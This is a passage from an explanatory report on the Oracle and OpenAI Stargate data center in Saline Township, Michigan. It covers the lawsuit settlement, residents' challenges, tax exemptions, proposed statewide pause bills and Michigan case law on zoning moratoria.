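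Lucas also raised the possibility that the developer would lose its private tenant and partner with a public university instead. The university would be exempt from local zoning, and the township could have been left with a data center it could not tax or control. The University of Michigan's project in Ypsilanti Township shows that a university might want a data center. There is no sign that Related Digital was looking for such a partner, but the settlement forbade it to sell or lease the property to a tax-exempt body.

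Lucas told Planet Detroit that the settlement was "the lesser of two evils." He told WEMU that nobody should read the vote as support for a data center (*Saline Township approves consent agreement for rejected data center*, 2025).

### What the township conceded and gained

Judge Julia Owdziej signed the settlement as a consent judgment dated 15 October, making it a binding court order. The township agreed to I-1 zoning for the property and to the developer's site plan of 14 August. It also agreed to create an industrial development district there and approve a property tax exemption.

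Saline Township residents lost the chance to petition for a referendum on the rezoning. Residents of nearby Augusta Township were trying to force a referendum over another data center at the time. When a Saline Township resident asked about doing the same at a November board meeting, Lucas replied that a referendum could not overturn a consent judgment, according to The Saline Post's *Embattled Saline Township Board on the Data Center*.

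In return, the township obtained limits on the project, which Sheldon describes most fully in *Saline Township Settles Lawsuit As Data Center Project Moves Forward*. The developer may build only a data center and its accessory buildings, and may not expand beyond the approved plan or add a solar farm. Buildings and parking lots must stand at least 75 feet from the property boundaries, with landscaped banks of earth to screen them along Michigan Avenue. About 200 acres of the site must remain farmland, wetland or open space, including 47.5 acres of wetlands under a permanent conservation easement.

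The judgment bars water-intensive evaporative cooling systems. The site may use water only for restrooms, landscaping, humidity control, fire protection and maintenance. The terms the board approved on 1 October also required monitoring wells and made the developer pay for repairs if its water use dried up a neighbor's well. The neighbor would have to prove that the data center was responsible, which could be hard for a household without a specialist's help.

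Noise from the data center may not exceed 55 decibels at the property line, a level Lucas compared to an ordinary conversation. As of June 2026, the township's draft noise ordinance for everyone else had a limit of 65 decibels. The developer must also set up a fund of $5 million to $10 million to pay for clearing the site if the data center closes.

The Saline Post's *Saline Township Board Approves Consent Agreement to Avoid Lawsuit, Awaits Response* recorded the developer's cash offer and the board's counteroffer on 1 October. Planet Detroit and Sheldon then reported different final amounts.

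| Payment | Developer's offer | Township's request | Final amount, Planet Detroit | Final amount, Sheldon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farmland preservation | $2 million | $4 million | $4 million | $2 million |
| Community investment | $2 million | $2 million | $2 million | $2 million |
| Fire services | $5 million | $8 million | $8 million | $8 million |
| Total | $9 million | $14 million | $14 million | $12 million |

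The $4 million figure for farmland is probably right, because the companies put their payments to the fire services and the two funds at $14 million, and the payments only add up to that with $4 million for farmland. Sheldon's figure matches the developer's original offer. If Planet Detroit's figures are correct, the township received everything it asked for on 1 October, $5 million more than the developer had offered. That fits Bruneau's suspicion that the township could have asked for more, but it does not show how much more the developer would have paid.

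### The announcement of Stargate

When the board settled, the developer had publicly described its tenant only as a large American technology company. On 30 October, two weeks after the judgment, the companies announced that the campus was for Oracle, a software and cloud computing company, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. It would be part of Stargate, their program to build data centers for artificial intelligence across the United States. Carmody reports in *Massive data center project announced for Michigan* that Governor Gretchen Whitmer's office called the campus the largest one-time investment in the state's history.

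DTE Energy, the electric utility for southeast Michigan, told Carmody that the campus's 1.4 gigawatts was about a quarter of its current capacity.

Residents confronted the board on 12 November. Josh Lebaron, who lives 500 yards from the property, said he wished the board had fought. Trustee Dean Marion replied that he and his colleagues still hated the project but that the township could not afford to fight companies of this size. Zink thought the judge would have favored the project because the governor wanted it. She offered no evidence, and Whitmer's announcement had come after the settlement. Another neighbor, a Marine Corps veteran, complained that construction lights shone through her window all night and that the board had not fought hard enough.

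### Kathryn Haushalter's challenge

Kathryn Haushalter lives 256 yards from the site. In December 2025 she asked the court to let her intervene in the closed case so that she could ask it to set aside the consent judgment.

Haushalter argued that the board's vote of 1 October violated Michigan's Open Meetings Act because, according to the meeting minutes, the board voted before it left closed session. Lucas and Clerk Kelly Marion told Planet Detroit that the minutes were wrong and that the board had reopened the meeting before voting. Haushalter also argued that the board had never voted in public on the final wording of the judgment.

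Her attorney, Robby Dube, also challenged the rezoning itself. He said the township's zoning ordinance prohibits conditional rezoning and requires officials to return any application that proposes conditions, so the board should never have considered Related Digital's request. The consent judgment, he argued, amounted to a conditional rezoning. Lucas replied that case law allows a consent judgment to rezone land and that several communities had used one this way.

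Judge Owdziej denied Haushalter's motion on 20 February 2026. She ruled that Haushalter had no right to intervene in a closed case and had asked too late. Meerschaert (2026), in *Lawsuit aimed at stopping Saline Township data center rejected*, reported that the judge accepted a 30-day deadline. The judge also rejected the claim that the board had voted in secret, because a video showed it voting in an open meeting.

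Alan Greene, the attorney for the developer and landowners, argued that many people had already relied on the judgment. According to Planet Detroit, he told the court that the developers had paid DTE a nonrefundable $40 million deposit and ordered $2 billion of specialized equipment.

Dube disagreed with the ruling on timing. He told Sheldon (2026), in *Judge Owdzie Denies Civil Suit Brought By Township Resident Kathryn Haushalter*, that Michigan courts had allowed people to intervene after a final judgment, and as late as ten years after a case began. Haushalter had waited about 60 days. Dube said she could appeal but had not decided whether to.

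The judge did not rule on whether the consent judgment was valid. Dube pointed out to WXYZ (*Judge rules against Saline Township resident's motion to intervene*, 2026) that the hearing was only about whether Haushalter could join the case. The claim of a secret vote looks weak given the video. Dube's argument about conditional rezoning is stronger, since The Sun Times News also described the July application as a conditional rezoning request.

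Haushalter and several other residents had filed a separate complaint against the township on 28 January. It was a mandamus claim, which asks a court to make officials carry out a legal duty, rather than another open-meetings case. The residents alleged that the township's zoning board of appeals had failed to hold a required hearing on a permit for temporary structures and fencing, and that the clerk had refused to publish a newspaper notice of the board's 14 January vote to rezone the site. Under the Michigan Zoning Enabling Act, residents who want a referendum on a rezoning have seven days after such a notice is published to declare that they will petition for one.

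The mandamus complaint was still pending when the judge ruled on 20 February. Neither case stopped construction, and the township was still carrying out the consent judgment in July. By August, Haushalter and Ellis Boal, an attorney from Charlevoix, were asking the State Tax Commission to deny the project's property tax exemption, according to Michigan Advance's *In bid to stop Saline Data Center tax break* (2026).

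### Construction in 2026

Concrete trucks were already on Michigan Avenue by the time of the February hearing. Saline Township had warned drivers to expect them from the week of 9 February, when workers would begin pouring foundations. In April the township's consulting engineer told the board that several foundations were under way and the roads were in place (Finch, *Saline Township Meeting Draws Tense Data Center Debate*, 2026). Later that month Related Digital and the investment firm Blackstone announced that they had secured the financing (Michigan Public, *Saline Township data center*, 2026).

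Whitmer joined the companies for a ceremony at the site on 1 June. The first building was nearly complete by then, though some news reports called the event a groundbreaking. Oracle (2026) said that the campus would have three single-story data center buildings of 550,000 square feet each and that more than 700 union tradespeople were working there. The companies promised $10 million to expand a recreation center in Saline, in addition to the payments in the consent judgment.

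The reported price of the campus rose from $7 billion when the companies announced it to $16 billion at the groundbreaking ceremony, according to *Walbridge breaks ground on $16B Stargate data center* (Obando, 2026). A month later it was more than $43 billion, according to *Saline Township to vote on 12-year tax break* (Braddock, 2026).

These figures probably do not all measure the same thing. Oracle gave the $43 billion valuation when it asked for a cut in its real and personal property taxes, so it probably includes the computers as well as the buildings. Its June announcement put investment in site construction at only a little over $5 billion. The higher valuation therefore does not mean the campus is six times larger than the one the board approved, and the consent judgment still forbids any expansion.

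In August, *Residents and officials feeling powerless in Michigan data center fights* (Figueroa Nogueira, 2026) gave 2027 as the project's completion date. John James, the Republican candidate for governor, spoke at a campaign stop outside the site on 2 October, according to *Governor’s race hits Saline Township, site of massive data center project* (Jackson, 2026).

### Would a pause have changed the result?

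In Saline Township, Jim Marion thought the developer had "pushed us too fast." Officials elsewhere concluded that they should have rules in place before a developer applied. Elaine Ferris, a member of Mason's city council for 18 years, told Figueroa Nogueira that her city began work on its zoning in late 2025 for this reason. Some residents thought the new rules would invite data centers instead, and Ferris faced a recall vote in November 2026.

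A pause would have given the township more time, but almost no Michigan community had one when Related Digital applied in July 2025, a month after Clark Township's pause. With a pause already in place, Saline Township's board would not have had to vote on the rezoning in September, and the plaintiffs would have had no refusal to challenge. They could still have sued over the pause itself. A developer did so in Gibraltar, south of Detroit, after the city imposed a one-year moratorium, according to CBS News' *Data center developer accuses Gibraltar city officials of unlawfully imposing 1-year moratorium* (2026).

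A pause would not have fixed the weakness in the township's zoning. Lucas blamed the township's position largely on its lack of industrial land and said other communities might be better able to resist. Unless the township had changed its zoning map during the pause, the developer could have applied again afterward and, if refused, brought the same claim on the same facts.

The township would have had to use the time to choose land for industry and rezone it, which would have removed some of the plaintiffs' best evidence. The data center might still have been built on this farmland, since the plaintiffs also argued that few other places in the township were suitable. If they were right, the board would have had to designate the same land or choose a site where nobody could build a data center, and that site would have been open to much the same objection as the empty I-1 district. The board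 could at least have written its own limits on noise and cooling before the developer arrived, but the $14 million came from bargaining over the lawsuit.

A pause might have stopped this project by driving away the tenant, Oracle, without making the township's zoning any easier to defend in court. At the November meeting, a resident asked whether the companies would have walked away if the township had not signed by 14 October. Several board members answered that Oracle might have left but that the landowners would still have sued. A pause of six months or a year would have lasted well past that date. This evidence is thin, and the developer might have found another tenant for a site with so much spare transmission capacity.

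In June 2026, Saline Township's planning commission discussed its own moratorium, which would pause new industrial zoning requests for six to twelve months but would not affect the data center, according to The Sun Times News' *Ordinances Reviewed by Saline Twp. Planning Commission* (2026). The township now has an industrial site, which Lucas thinks could protect it against another claim of exclusionary zoning.

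## State tax exemptions, local tax revenue and bills for a statewide pause

In July 2025, Related Digital applied to build a data center in Saline Township, three months after Michigan stopped taxing the equipment that large data centers buy. According to the Citizens Research Council of Michigan's *Local Government Considerations in Hyperscale Data Center Development* (2026), state tax policy brought the hyperscale proposals to Michigan, and local governments then had to decide on them without having sought that role.

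### The exemption from sales and use tax

Michigan charges a 6 percent sales tax on goods sold in the state and a 6 percent use tax on goods bought elsewhere but used in Michigan. Separate acts exempted data centers from each tax. Senator Kevin Hertel, a Democrat, sponsored the use tax bill with co-sponsors from both parties, according to MichiganVotes' *2023 Senate Bill 237* (2023). Data Center Dynamics, a trade publication, reported a 64–45 vote in which many Republicans joined the Democratic majority. Governor Whitmer signed the use tax bill on 31 December 2024 and the matching sales tax bill on 17 January 2025, according to *Michigan Expands Sales Tax Exemption for Data Center Equipment* (Davis, 2025). Both acts took effect in April 2025.

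The exemption covers much more than computers. The text of the Michigan Legislature's *House Bill No. 4906* (2024) lists servers, racks, wiring, batteries, backup generators, cooling equipment and software, along with the building materials for the data center itself. To qualify as an enterprise data center, a facility has to meet several conditions:

- The company and its affiliates invest at least $250 million in it.
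- They create at least 30 full-time jobs that pay 150 percent or more of the region's median wage, and keep them until the exemption ends.
- They obtain clean energy equal to 90 percent of the facility's forecast electricity use.
- The facility uses water from a municipal system with capacity to spare.
- It earns a green building certification within three years of opening.

A company applies to the Michigan Strategic Fund, a state economic development body, for a certificate and has up to six years to meet the conditions. The exemption runs to the end of 2050, or to the end of 2065 on a former power plant site or a brownfield (previously developed land with a redevelopment plan). The fund may not issue new certificates after 2029, but a company that already has one can keep buying tax-free, including when it replaces its servers.

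If a facility stops qualifying within ten years, the company must repay all the tax it avoided, with interest. After ten years, the Michigan Strategic Fund can reduce the repayment. The fund's *Enterprise Data Center Sales and Use Tax Exemption Guidelines* set an application fee of $50,000 and an administrative fee of 0.25 percent of the minimum investment, spread over the term. On a $250 million investment, the administrative fee is $625,000, or about $25,000 a year for 25 years.

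The Saline Township campus may not qualify for the newer exemption. The acts call for municipal water, but the campus will use groundwater from on-site wells, according to the Citizens Research Council. The acts also describe a facility that one company and its affiliates develop, own and operate, but Related Digital is developing this one for Oracle. Oracle might instead be able to use an older exemption for businesses that keep equipment in another company's data center. The same acts extend that exemption from 2035 to 2050. Residents would have trouble checking which exemption, if any, applies, because the fund is not allowed to publish information that could identify a particular data center.

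### What the exemption costs the state

A company that buys $1 billion of taxable equipment would ordinarily owe $60 million in tax, but with a certificate it owes nothing. In the Michigan Legislature's *Use & Sales Tax; Enterprise Data Center*, the Senate Fiscal Agency, which estimates the cost of bills for legislators, made the same calculation for the smallest eligible project, a $250 million investment. If all of that investment were taxable, the state would collect at least $15 million less.

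About 73 percent of sales tax revenue goes to the School Aid Fund, which supports public schools, and 10 percent goes to local governments. If the whole $60 million in the first example were sales tax, schools would lose about $44 million and local governments $6 million. The agency pointed out that the bills did not make up the schools' loss.

The agency's estimate for the whole program, made before Michigan had a hyperscale project, now looks far too low. The journalist Kelly House (2024) reported that the agency expected the exemptions to reduce state and local revenue by more than $90 million through 2065, which is the tax on $1.5 billion of purchases over four decades. Oracle has valued the Saline Township campus alone at $43 billion. If half of that were exempt equipment, the uncollected tax would be about $1.3 billion, or 14 times the estimate, not counting tax on replacement servers.

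Without the exemption, Michigan would not have collected all of this money. It would have collected the tax only from companies that still built there, and not from any that chose Ohio or Indiana instead.

The exemption requires 30 jobs regardless of the project's size. It costs about $500,000 per required job at the minimum investment and $2 million per job with $1 billion of equipment. Developers may create more jobs than the law requires, and Related Digital and Blackstone have promised 450 at the Saline Township site, according to Michigan Public.

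### What a host community can collect

A host community's main income from a data center is property tax, which applies to land and buildings (real property) and to equipment (personal property). The township shares the revenue with the county, the schools and other taxing bodies, each with its own rate.

Michigan also lets communities reduce this tax through the Industrial Facilities Tax exemption, which comes from the Michigan Legislature's *Plant Rehabilitation and Industrial Development Districts* (1974). The Village of Millington's *Tax Incentive Policies and Procedures* (2026) describes the law as a benefit for companies that build new plants or modernize obsolete ones. The community first creates an industrial development district. The company then applies for an exemption certificate, the local board votes on the application, and the State Tax Commission makes the final decision.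 A company with a certificate pays a separate, lower tax instead of the ordinary property tax. Both of Michigan's large data center projects have sought a 12-year, 50 percent reduction.

The Van Buren Township board created a district of about 280 acres and granted a tax exemption for Google's one-gigawatt data center near the Detroit airport, the Belleville Area Independent reported. The township's planning commission then approved the site plan in October 2026, which was the last major permit the project needed, according to *Township vote paves way for Michigan's second hyperscale data center* (House, 2026). Even with the 50 percent tax reduction, the township expects the project to pay all taxing bodies an average of $9.3 million a year over the first 12 years, including $1.8 million to the township itself.

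The Citizens Research Council applied the same method to Saline Township, where Oracle has sought the exemption on $43 billion of property. It estimated that all taxing bodies together would receive nearly $50 million a year in tax revenue, including about $3.5 million for the township. The township, whose board has to answer to the neighbors, would get only 7 percent of the total, but that would be more than four times what it now collects in property tax.

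Estimates for the Saline Township campus vary widely:

| Estimate | All taxing bodies, per year | Township, per year | Schools, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle (2025) | — | At least $1.6 million | $8 million |
| Bridge Michigan, July 2026 | $147 million | — | $105 million |
| Citizens Research Council, September 2026 | Nearly $50 million | About $3.5 million | — |

Oracle made its estimate before it raised the valuation to $43 billion. The other two estimates both use that valuation, but the $147 million estimate is three times the Citizens Research Council's. The council, which calls its figure rough, counted only 60 percent of the $43 billion to allow for equipment losing value. Even if the $147 million estimate made no such allowance, adding one would lower it only to about $88 million, so the two estimates must also differ in the tax rates or the property they count. The money for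 schools may not make local schools richer, since most of it would pass through the state's school funding formula, township officials told Saline Summit.

Revenue will also rise and fall from year to year, because much of the taxable value is in computers. If $1 billion of servers lost a fifth of their original value every year, the township and the other taxing bodies would be taxing only $400 million after three years. The value would jump again when the company bought new servers. Van Buren Township expects total annual payments to range from $6.3 million to $12.7 million for this reason.

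The council warns that a small government could come to depend on such uneven payments from one property, and that the owner could bring a costly appeal of its assessment. It suggests negotiating a guaranteed minimum payment in return for the exemption. It also cites Loudoun County, Virginia, which has used data center revenue to fund services generously and cut residential tax rates.

These figures allow a rough comparison with the state exemption. Under the council's estimate for Saline Township, each $1 billion of property would bring in about $1.2 million a year, or $14 million over the 12 years of reduced tax. Under Bridge Michigan's figures, it would bring in $41 million over the same period. Both totals are below the $60 million in sales or use tax that the state waives on $1 billion of equipment. The comparison slightly overstates the waived tax because a campus's value includes construction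 labor, which the sales tax would not have covered. Without the local reduction, Bridge Michigan's figures imply about $82 million over 12 years.

### Saline Township's vote on Oracle's tax break

The October 2025 consent judgment required Saline Township to approve the Industrial Facilities Tax exemption. By the time Oracle applied in the summer of 2026, the valuation had grown so much that the exemption appeared to be the largest local tax break in Michigan's history, according to *As data centers grow in Michigan, officials ask* (Gardner, 2026).

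The board put off its first vote for a week. On 14 July, after residents had spoken against the project for nearly two hours, it approved the 12-year, 50 percent reduction but applied it to only $4.8 billion of property. Board members reasoned that the project had been worth that much when they settled. Under the cap, the break would have been worth less than $20 million a year instead of $147 million, Bridge Michigan reported. Over 12 years the difference comes to more than $1.5 billion. The board also reserved the right to recover the unpaid taxes if the data center was not finished or did not operate for the full 12 years.

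The cap lasted three days. David Landry, the lawyer who defended the township in 2025, advised that the consent judgment required the larger exemption, according to WEMU's *Saline Township reverses course, gives full tax break to Oracle* (2026). Planet Detroit (2026) reported that the board voted 5–0 on 17 July to remove the cap. Tom Hammond, by then the township supervisor, said the board was still willing to fight but would not say how.

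The exemption still needed the State Tax Commission's approval. Ellis Boal, the attorney opposing it, argued that the township had created its industrial development district without the legally required public hearing. The published minutes record a hearing, but Boal told WEMU, in *Attorney challenges Saline Township tax break for Oracle's data center* (2026), that a video of the meeting shows none took place. The Michigan State Tax Commission's *Draft Meeting Minutes of the State Tax Commission* (2026) record that he introduced himself at its 18 August meeting and said he would return to speak about an abatement. On 1 September, the Citizens Research Council still described the exemption as undecided, and the commission's next meeting was due on 20 October.

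Refusing the exemption could cost both the township and Oracle money. The council says the developer's payments under the consent judgment depend on the exemption, but Oracle would owe the full property tax without it.

Under the state acts, an enterprise data center loses its sales and use tax exemption if it receives a property tax break, unless the governing body of every affected city, village, township and county approves by resolution. A county board could therefore object to a deal that a township had accepted. The acts do not require approval from school districts, although education receives more than two-thirds of the property tax from the Saline Township campus, according to Bridge Michigan's figures.

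### The case for and against the incentives

According to The Gander (2025), Whitmer's office said the companies chose Saline Township partly because of tax incentives, along with the state's technology and construction workforce and two nearby universities. In her announcement, which appears in The Saline Post's *Gov. Whitmer Announces Open AI, Oracle Behind Saline Township Data Center*, Whitmer called the bipartisan tax legislation a "key factor." Supporters of the exemption had told legislators that other states were already competing for these projects.

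The Saline Township developers promise 2,500 union construction jobs, 450 jobs on the site and another 1,500 across the county. Oracle said in a statement to WXYZ that the expected revenue is more than 2,000 times what the land would have yielded as farmland.

That comparison is less impressive than it sounds, because farmland generates very little tax and almost any large industry would generate far more. A better argument for the exemption is that a state cannot tax equipment a company installs somewhere else. The governor's office had an interest in crediting a law she had signed, but the Citizens Research Council also thinks the exemption drew developers to Michigan. Neither has shown that a smaller exemption would have failed to attract them. Saline Township also offered developers several high-voltage lines with unused capacity.

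Critics object to adding a local tax break to a state one. Gardner reported that some policymakers doubted whether a break meant for manufacturers with large workforces suits data centers, which employ few people once running. Michigan Public (2026) reported that Tim Bruneau, who had opposed the 2025 settlement, complained at a township meeting in July that the companies would keep asking for more and sue when they did not get it.

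The Mackinac Center, a free-market research group, considers fears about data centers overblown and wants Michigan to welcome them, but it objects to incentives. Its *Michigan legislators consider a variety of proposals, many bad, on data centers* (2026) argues that the state should not use the tax code to pick favorites. In September 2026 Jim Runestad, a Republican state senator, said he would introduce a bill to repeal the sales and use tax exemptions. He argued that taxpayers deserved more transparency and that corporations should not get special treatment, according to *Michigan Data Center Tax Breaks Could Be Repealed Under New State Legislation* (Ford, 2026).

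Repeal might discourage future proposals, but it would not give townships new powers over developers who still wanted to build. It also would not affect local property tax breaks, which come from the 1974 law.

### The House bills for a statewide pause

On 26 February 2026, a day after Cascade Township's vote, a group of state representatives introduced three bills to pause data centers across Michigan until 1 April 2027. Jennifer Wortz, a Republican from Quincy, sponsored the main bill, House Bill 5594. She had nine co-sponsors, five Republicans and four Democrats, according to MichiganVotes' *2026 House Bill 5594* (2026).

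Her bill would stop local governments and the state environment department from issuing permits or other approvals for data centers. It would also bar anyone from starting to operate one before the pause ended. Violators of that ban could be fined up to $1,000 a day, and county prosecutors or the attorney general could enforce it, according to BillTrack50, a legislation tracker. A year of fines would total at most $365,000, which would hardly deter the owner of a multibillion-dollar campus. The permit freeze would matter more than the fines to a project that had not yet been approved.

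Dylan Wegela, a Democrat from Garden City, sponsored House Bill 5595 (MichiganVotes, *2026 House Bill 5595*, 2026), which would bar the Michigan Public Service Commission from approving electricity contracts or rates for data centers during the same period. Wortz's bill could take effect only if the third bill, House Bill 5596, or a matching Senate bill also became law.

The two sponsors wanted the pause for somewhat different reasons. Wortz told WKAR (2026) that she was "not anti-data center" but thought developers should look at brownfields in cities such as Flint, Saginaw and Benton Harbor before taking farmland. Michigan Public (2026) reported that Wegela said at a rally in June that the state needed time to protect jobs and the environment and to consider what kind of future with artificial intelligence it wanted.

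A statewide pause would have kept developers turned away by one township from getting approval in the next. Local moratoria cannot do that, and they have no effect on utility contracts. But the House bills would also have stopped communities that wanted a data center from approving one, including cities with the brownfields Wortz preferred.

The bills went to the House Government Operations Committee, News From The States reported. Wegela had told WKAR that he did not expect them to pass easily and mainly wanted to force a debate. Whitmer had already said she would not support a statewide moratorium.

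### The Senate bills and the proposals to regulate

Senators later introduced three bills for their own pause. Senate Bill 1018 would halt data center approvals and operation, Senate Bill 1019 would amend the zoning law, and Senate Bill 1020 would stop the Public Service Commission from approving utility agreements. Michigan Public described the Senate proposal as a one-year pause, but its end date was also 1 April 2027, so a bill that became law in early December 2026 would have paused data centers for less than four months.

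Other legislators preferred permanent rules. On 18 June, Senate Democrats proposed capping data centers' water use and requiring developers to cover at least two decades of electricity costs in advance. They also wanted to restrict the nondisclosure agreements that officials sign with developers (Jackson, 2026, *New data center regulations proposed in the Michigan Senate*). Their package included rules for workers as well (Hermani, 2026, *Michigan Senate Democrats push for stricter data center energy, worker rules*).

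The package would not pause permits. Senator Mallory McMorrow told Michigan Public that making companies pay for new power connections could benefit everyone by adding generation to the grid. Senator Erika Geiss wanted to keep private companies from exploiting public water systems for profit. The bills would have to pass the Democratic-led Senate and the Republican-led House.

House members had introduced regulatory bills of their own, which the Mackinac Center listed in August alongside the Senate's pause:

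| House bill | Main terms |
|---|---|
| 5777 | Registration, financial security and regular reports from large data centers; prevailing wages for construction; a fund to reimburse local governments |
| 5786 | Hiring priorities and apprenticeships on enterprise data center construction |
| 5787 | Labor standards as a condition of the sales tax exemption |
| 5881 and 5882 | A procedure for local governments to pause large data centers and cryptocurrency mines, with public input and impact studies |
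| 5982 | A formal hearing before the Public Service Commission approves preferential electric rates |

Bills 5881 and 5882 come closest to what townships were already doing. They would set a procedure for local pauses in state law, which might make the pauses easier to defend. They would also require impact studies that a small township could struggle to afford. The Mackinac Center opposed the regulatory bills too, arguing that the state should apply the same land, water and energy rules to every company.

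Whitmer moved toward regulation without accepting a pause. On 15 July, the day after Saline Township voted to cap Oracle's tax break, she proposed that data centers pay the full cost of their construction and operation so that residents' costs would not rise, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *Gov. Whitmer proposes new data center safeguards for Michigan* (2026). The proposal was compatible with her support for the projects because it dealt with who pays for data centers rather than whether to build them.

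The Senate pause and the House regulatory bills were still proposals when the Mackinac Center listed them on 25 August. Any bill that does not pass by the end of December 2026 lapses with the two-year legislative session, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in January. A new pause bill would need a later end date, and Whitmer's successor, who takes office on 1 January 2027, would decide whether to sign it.

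## What Michigan law allows a moratorium to do

Michigan has no statutory procedure for local pauses of the kind that House Bills 5881 and 5882 would create. No state statute expressly authorizes a moratorium on development. Varnum, whose clients are developers, says so, as does *Data Center Zoning Considerations* (Anema, 2026), a presentation for township officials by a lawyer who advises municipalities. Courts have nevertheless upheld short moratoria that officials adopted in good faith and that protected public health, safety and welfare.

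### The decisions behind the power to pause

Local governments usually rely on their police power to adopt a moratorium. MSU Extension's *Caution* explains that they can do so if the lack of rules for a particular land use threatens public health, safety and welfare. Section 201 of the Michigan Zoning Enabling Act, which lets a community regulate land development through zoning, may also give them implied authority.

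The main court decisions concern development other than data centers, and MSU Extension's *A zoning moratorium should only be done with caution* collects several of them. In 1973 the Michigan Court of Appeals did not strike down a temporary stop on demolition permits in the Heritage Hill area of Grand Rapids, which it described as a moratorium for "a reasonably limited time." In 1977 the same court found nothing legally wrong with Harrison Township's brief moratorium on sewer connections.

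In 2005, a federal appeals court ruled on Bronco's Entertainment's lawsuit against Van Buren Township, where Google now plans a data center. The court held that the township's 182-day moratorium was reasonably short, so it did not violate due process or restrain speech in advance.

Courts presume that a zoning ordinance is valid. Dalton and Tomich's *What Are Zoning Moratoriums?*, an article from a land-use law firm, cites the Michigan Supreme Court's 2010 decision in *Kyser v Kasson Township*, which requires a developer who challenges an ordinance to prove that it is arbitrary and unreasonable. According to one legal expert, moratoria typically hold up in court (Allnutt, 2026, *Gibraltar faces data center developer lawsuit after city passes moratorium*).

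In 1983 the Michigan Court of Appeals gave St. Joseph Township credit for adopting a moratorium while it replaced an invalid ordinance, but remarked that courts do not regard moratoria favorably. Varnum's lawyers write that a moratorium can work "as a shield or as a sword," and officials who use one only to keep a developer out have a weak claim to good faith. In June 2026, when Augusta Township's planning commission reviewed a general procedure for moratoria, its chair also said that a township could not use a moratorium just to delay something and needed findings to support it (*Planning Commission Meeting Minutes*, 2026).

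### Compensation for a temporary stop

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. A regulation that goes too far can count as a taking even if the owner keeps the land. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), landowners near Lake Tahoe argued that they were automatically entitled to compensation because the agency had halted building for 32 months while it wrote a regional plan.

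The US Supreme Court disagreed. It held that a temporary stop is not automatically a taking, so courts must weigh the facts of each case, including the owner's financial loss and what the owner could reasonably have expected to build. The justices accepted the 32 months but suggested that a moratorium of more than a year might deserve special skepticism.

Most owners of potential data center sites in Michigan would have a weaker takings claim than the Tahoe landowners, who could build almost nothing during the halt. A data center pause stops only one use, so the owner can keep farming the land or build whatever else the zoning allows. In 2001 the Michigan Court of Appeals rejected a takings claim over a moratorium in Montague Township. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan cited that ruling and others like it in *Tuscola Wind III, LLC v. Ellington Township* (2018).

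Even if a township's moratorium survives a federal constitutional challenge under *Tahoe-Sierra*, a court can still strike it down under Michigan law, which determines whether the board had the power to adopt it and did so properly.

### Section 207 and the need for a data center

To prove exclusionary zoning under section 207 of the Zoning Enabling Act, a developer has to show that a zoning ordinance or decision totally prohibits a land use and that there is a demonstrated need for that use. The claim fails if the community has no appropriate location for the use or if the use is unlawful.

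**Total prohibition.** The prohibition has to cover the whole city or township, so a ban on data centers in farmland doesn't count if an industrial district allows them. Zoning is judged by its effect, so an ordinance that permits data centers but sets noise or distance standards no developer could meet might still count as a prohibition. Anema had not yet seen such a case in Michigan but advised townships to avoid such "de facto" bans. It is also unclear whether a township that allows small data centers but no hyperscale ones has prohibited a land use or only limited its size.

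A developer could argue that even a temporary ban on data centers counts as a prohibition under section 207. The judge in the Ellington Township case observed that a moratorium on wind turbines had temporarily prevented any use of land for them in the township, but he was deciding whether the moratorium was a form of zoning and did not rule on section 207. The developer's argument seems weak against a six-month pause with a definite end, and stronger if a board keeps extending the pause.

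**Demonstrated need.** The need can be in the community itself or in "the surrounding area within the state," and section 207 does not define how far that area extends. According to the Citizens Research Council of Michigan, the rule dates from 1978 and responded to local zoning that kept out mobile home parks. Need is fairly easy to understand for housing, because people have to live within reach of their work and families. But a data center can serve the same customers from hundreds of miles away, because data travels at nearly the speed of light.

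The answer may therefore depend on whose need counts. The developer of a hyperscale campus serving users nationwide may have little evidence that people in the area need a data center nearby. But if a court asks whether companies need sites in the area, the developer can point to its own application, its tenant and the scarcity of land beside high-voltage lines with spare capacity. The question of need came up in the Saline suit, but the parties settled before a judge could answer it.

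A solar case, *Sandstone Creek Solar, LLC v Township of Benton* (Michigan Court of Appeals, 2021), came closer to an answer. After a developer acquired interests in about 850 acres of farmland, Benton Township adopted rules that kept large solar projects out of farming districts. The trial judge rejected the exclusionary zoning claim because the developer had not shown a need for solar power in or around the township. The appeals court sent that claim back because the developer had received no notice that the judge might dismiss it, but did not decide whether the judge was right about need.

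Because a data center is a lawful use, a community seeking an exception would have to argue that it has no appropriate location for one. That argument could help a small or fully built-up township, or one without enough electric capacity. Michael Homier, a lawyer who advises municipalities, told Michigan Public that some places may lack suitable land or resources. The exception probably would not protect a township merely because its zoning map leaves no room for industry, since the map is often what the developer is challenging.

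Lawyers give townships different advice about whether they can exclude data centers. Anema tells officials that an outright ban generally violates the law. Baldori Law's *Michigan Data Center Project Tracker* (2026), from a firm that works with residents, stresses that section 207 is conditional and does not oblige every township to allow every proposal. The Citizens Research Council thinks that zoning which effectively prohibits hyperscale data centers might survive in court, but notes that no one has litigated the question directly. Section 207's wording supports the conditional reading, but Anema's advice is safer for a township that cannot risk being the test case.

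### Ordinance or resolution

An ordinance is a local law, while a resolution is a formal decision that a board can usually make with one vote. Eagle Township used a resolution, the quicker option, for its data center moratorium in February 2026. Ellington Township, in Michigan's Thumb region, lost a lawsuit after using a resolution to adopt a moratorium on wind turbines.

A company planned 55 turbines in Tuscola County, 19 of them in Ellington Township. The township's zoning ordinance allowed turbines as a special land use, and the company applied for a permit. Voters then elected four new members to the five-member board. On 22 November 2016, two days after taking office, the four outvoted the fifth member and passed a resolution pausing wind projects for twelve months, with an option to renew. The planning commission stopped considering the application.

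Judge Thomas Ludington declared the moratorium void in March 2018 for two independent reasons. First, he found that it was zoning, because officials had to consider turbine applications before the vote and could not afterward. The township therefore had to follow the Zoning Enabling Act's procedures, and it admitted that it had not. Second, he held that even if the moratorium was not zoning, a board cannot suspend an ordinance by resolution, because Michigan courts require an act "of equal dignity," which means another ordinance.

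The Michigan Court of Appeals had reached a different result in 2009. Orion Township had paused development applications in one area by resolution for 120 days, then extended the pause by 180 days. The judges upheld the pause as a short-term measure that only deferred decisions while the township reviewed its master plan. Applicants could also ask for a waiver. Ludington doubted that the Michigan Supreme Court would follow this reasoning in Ellington's case, partly because Ellington's moratorium was longer and had no waiver.

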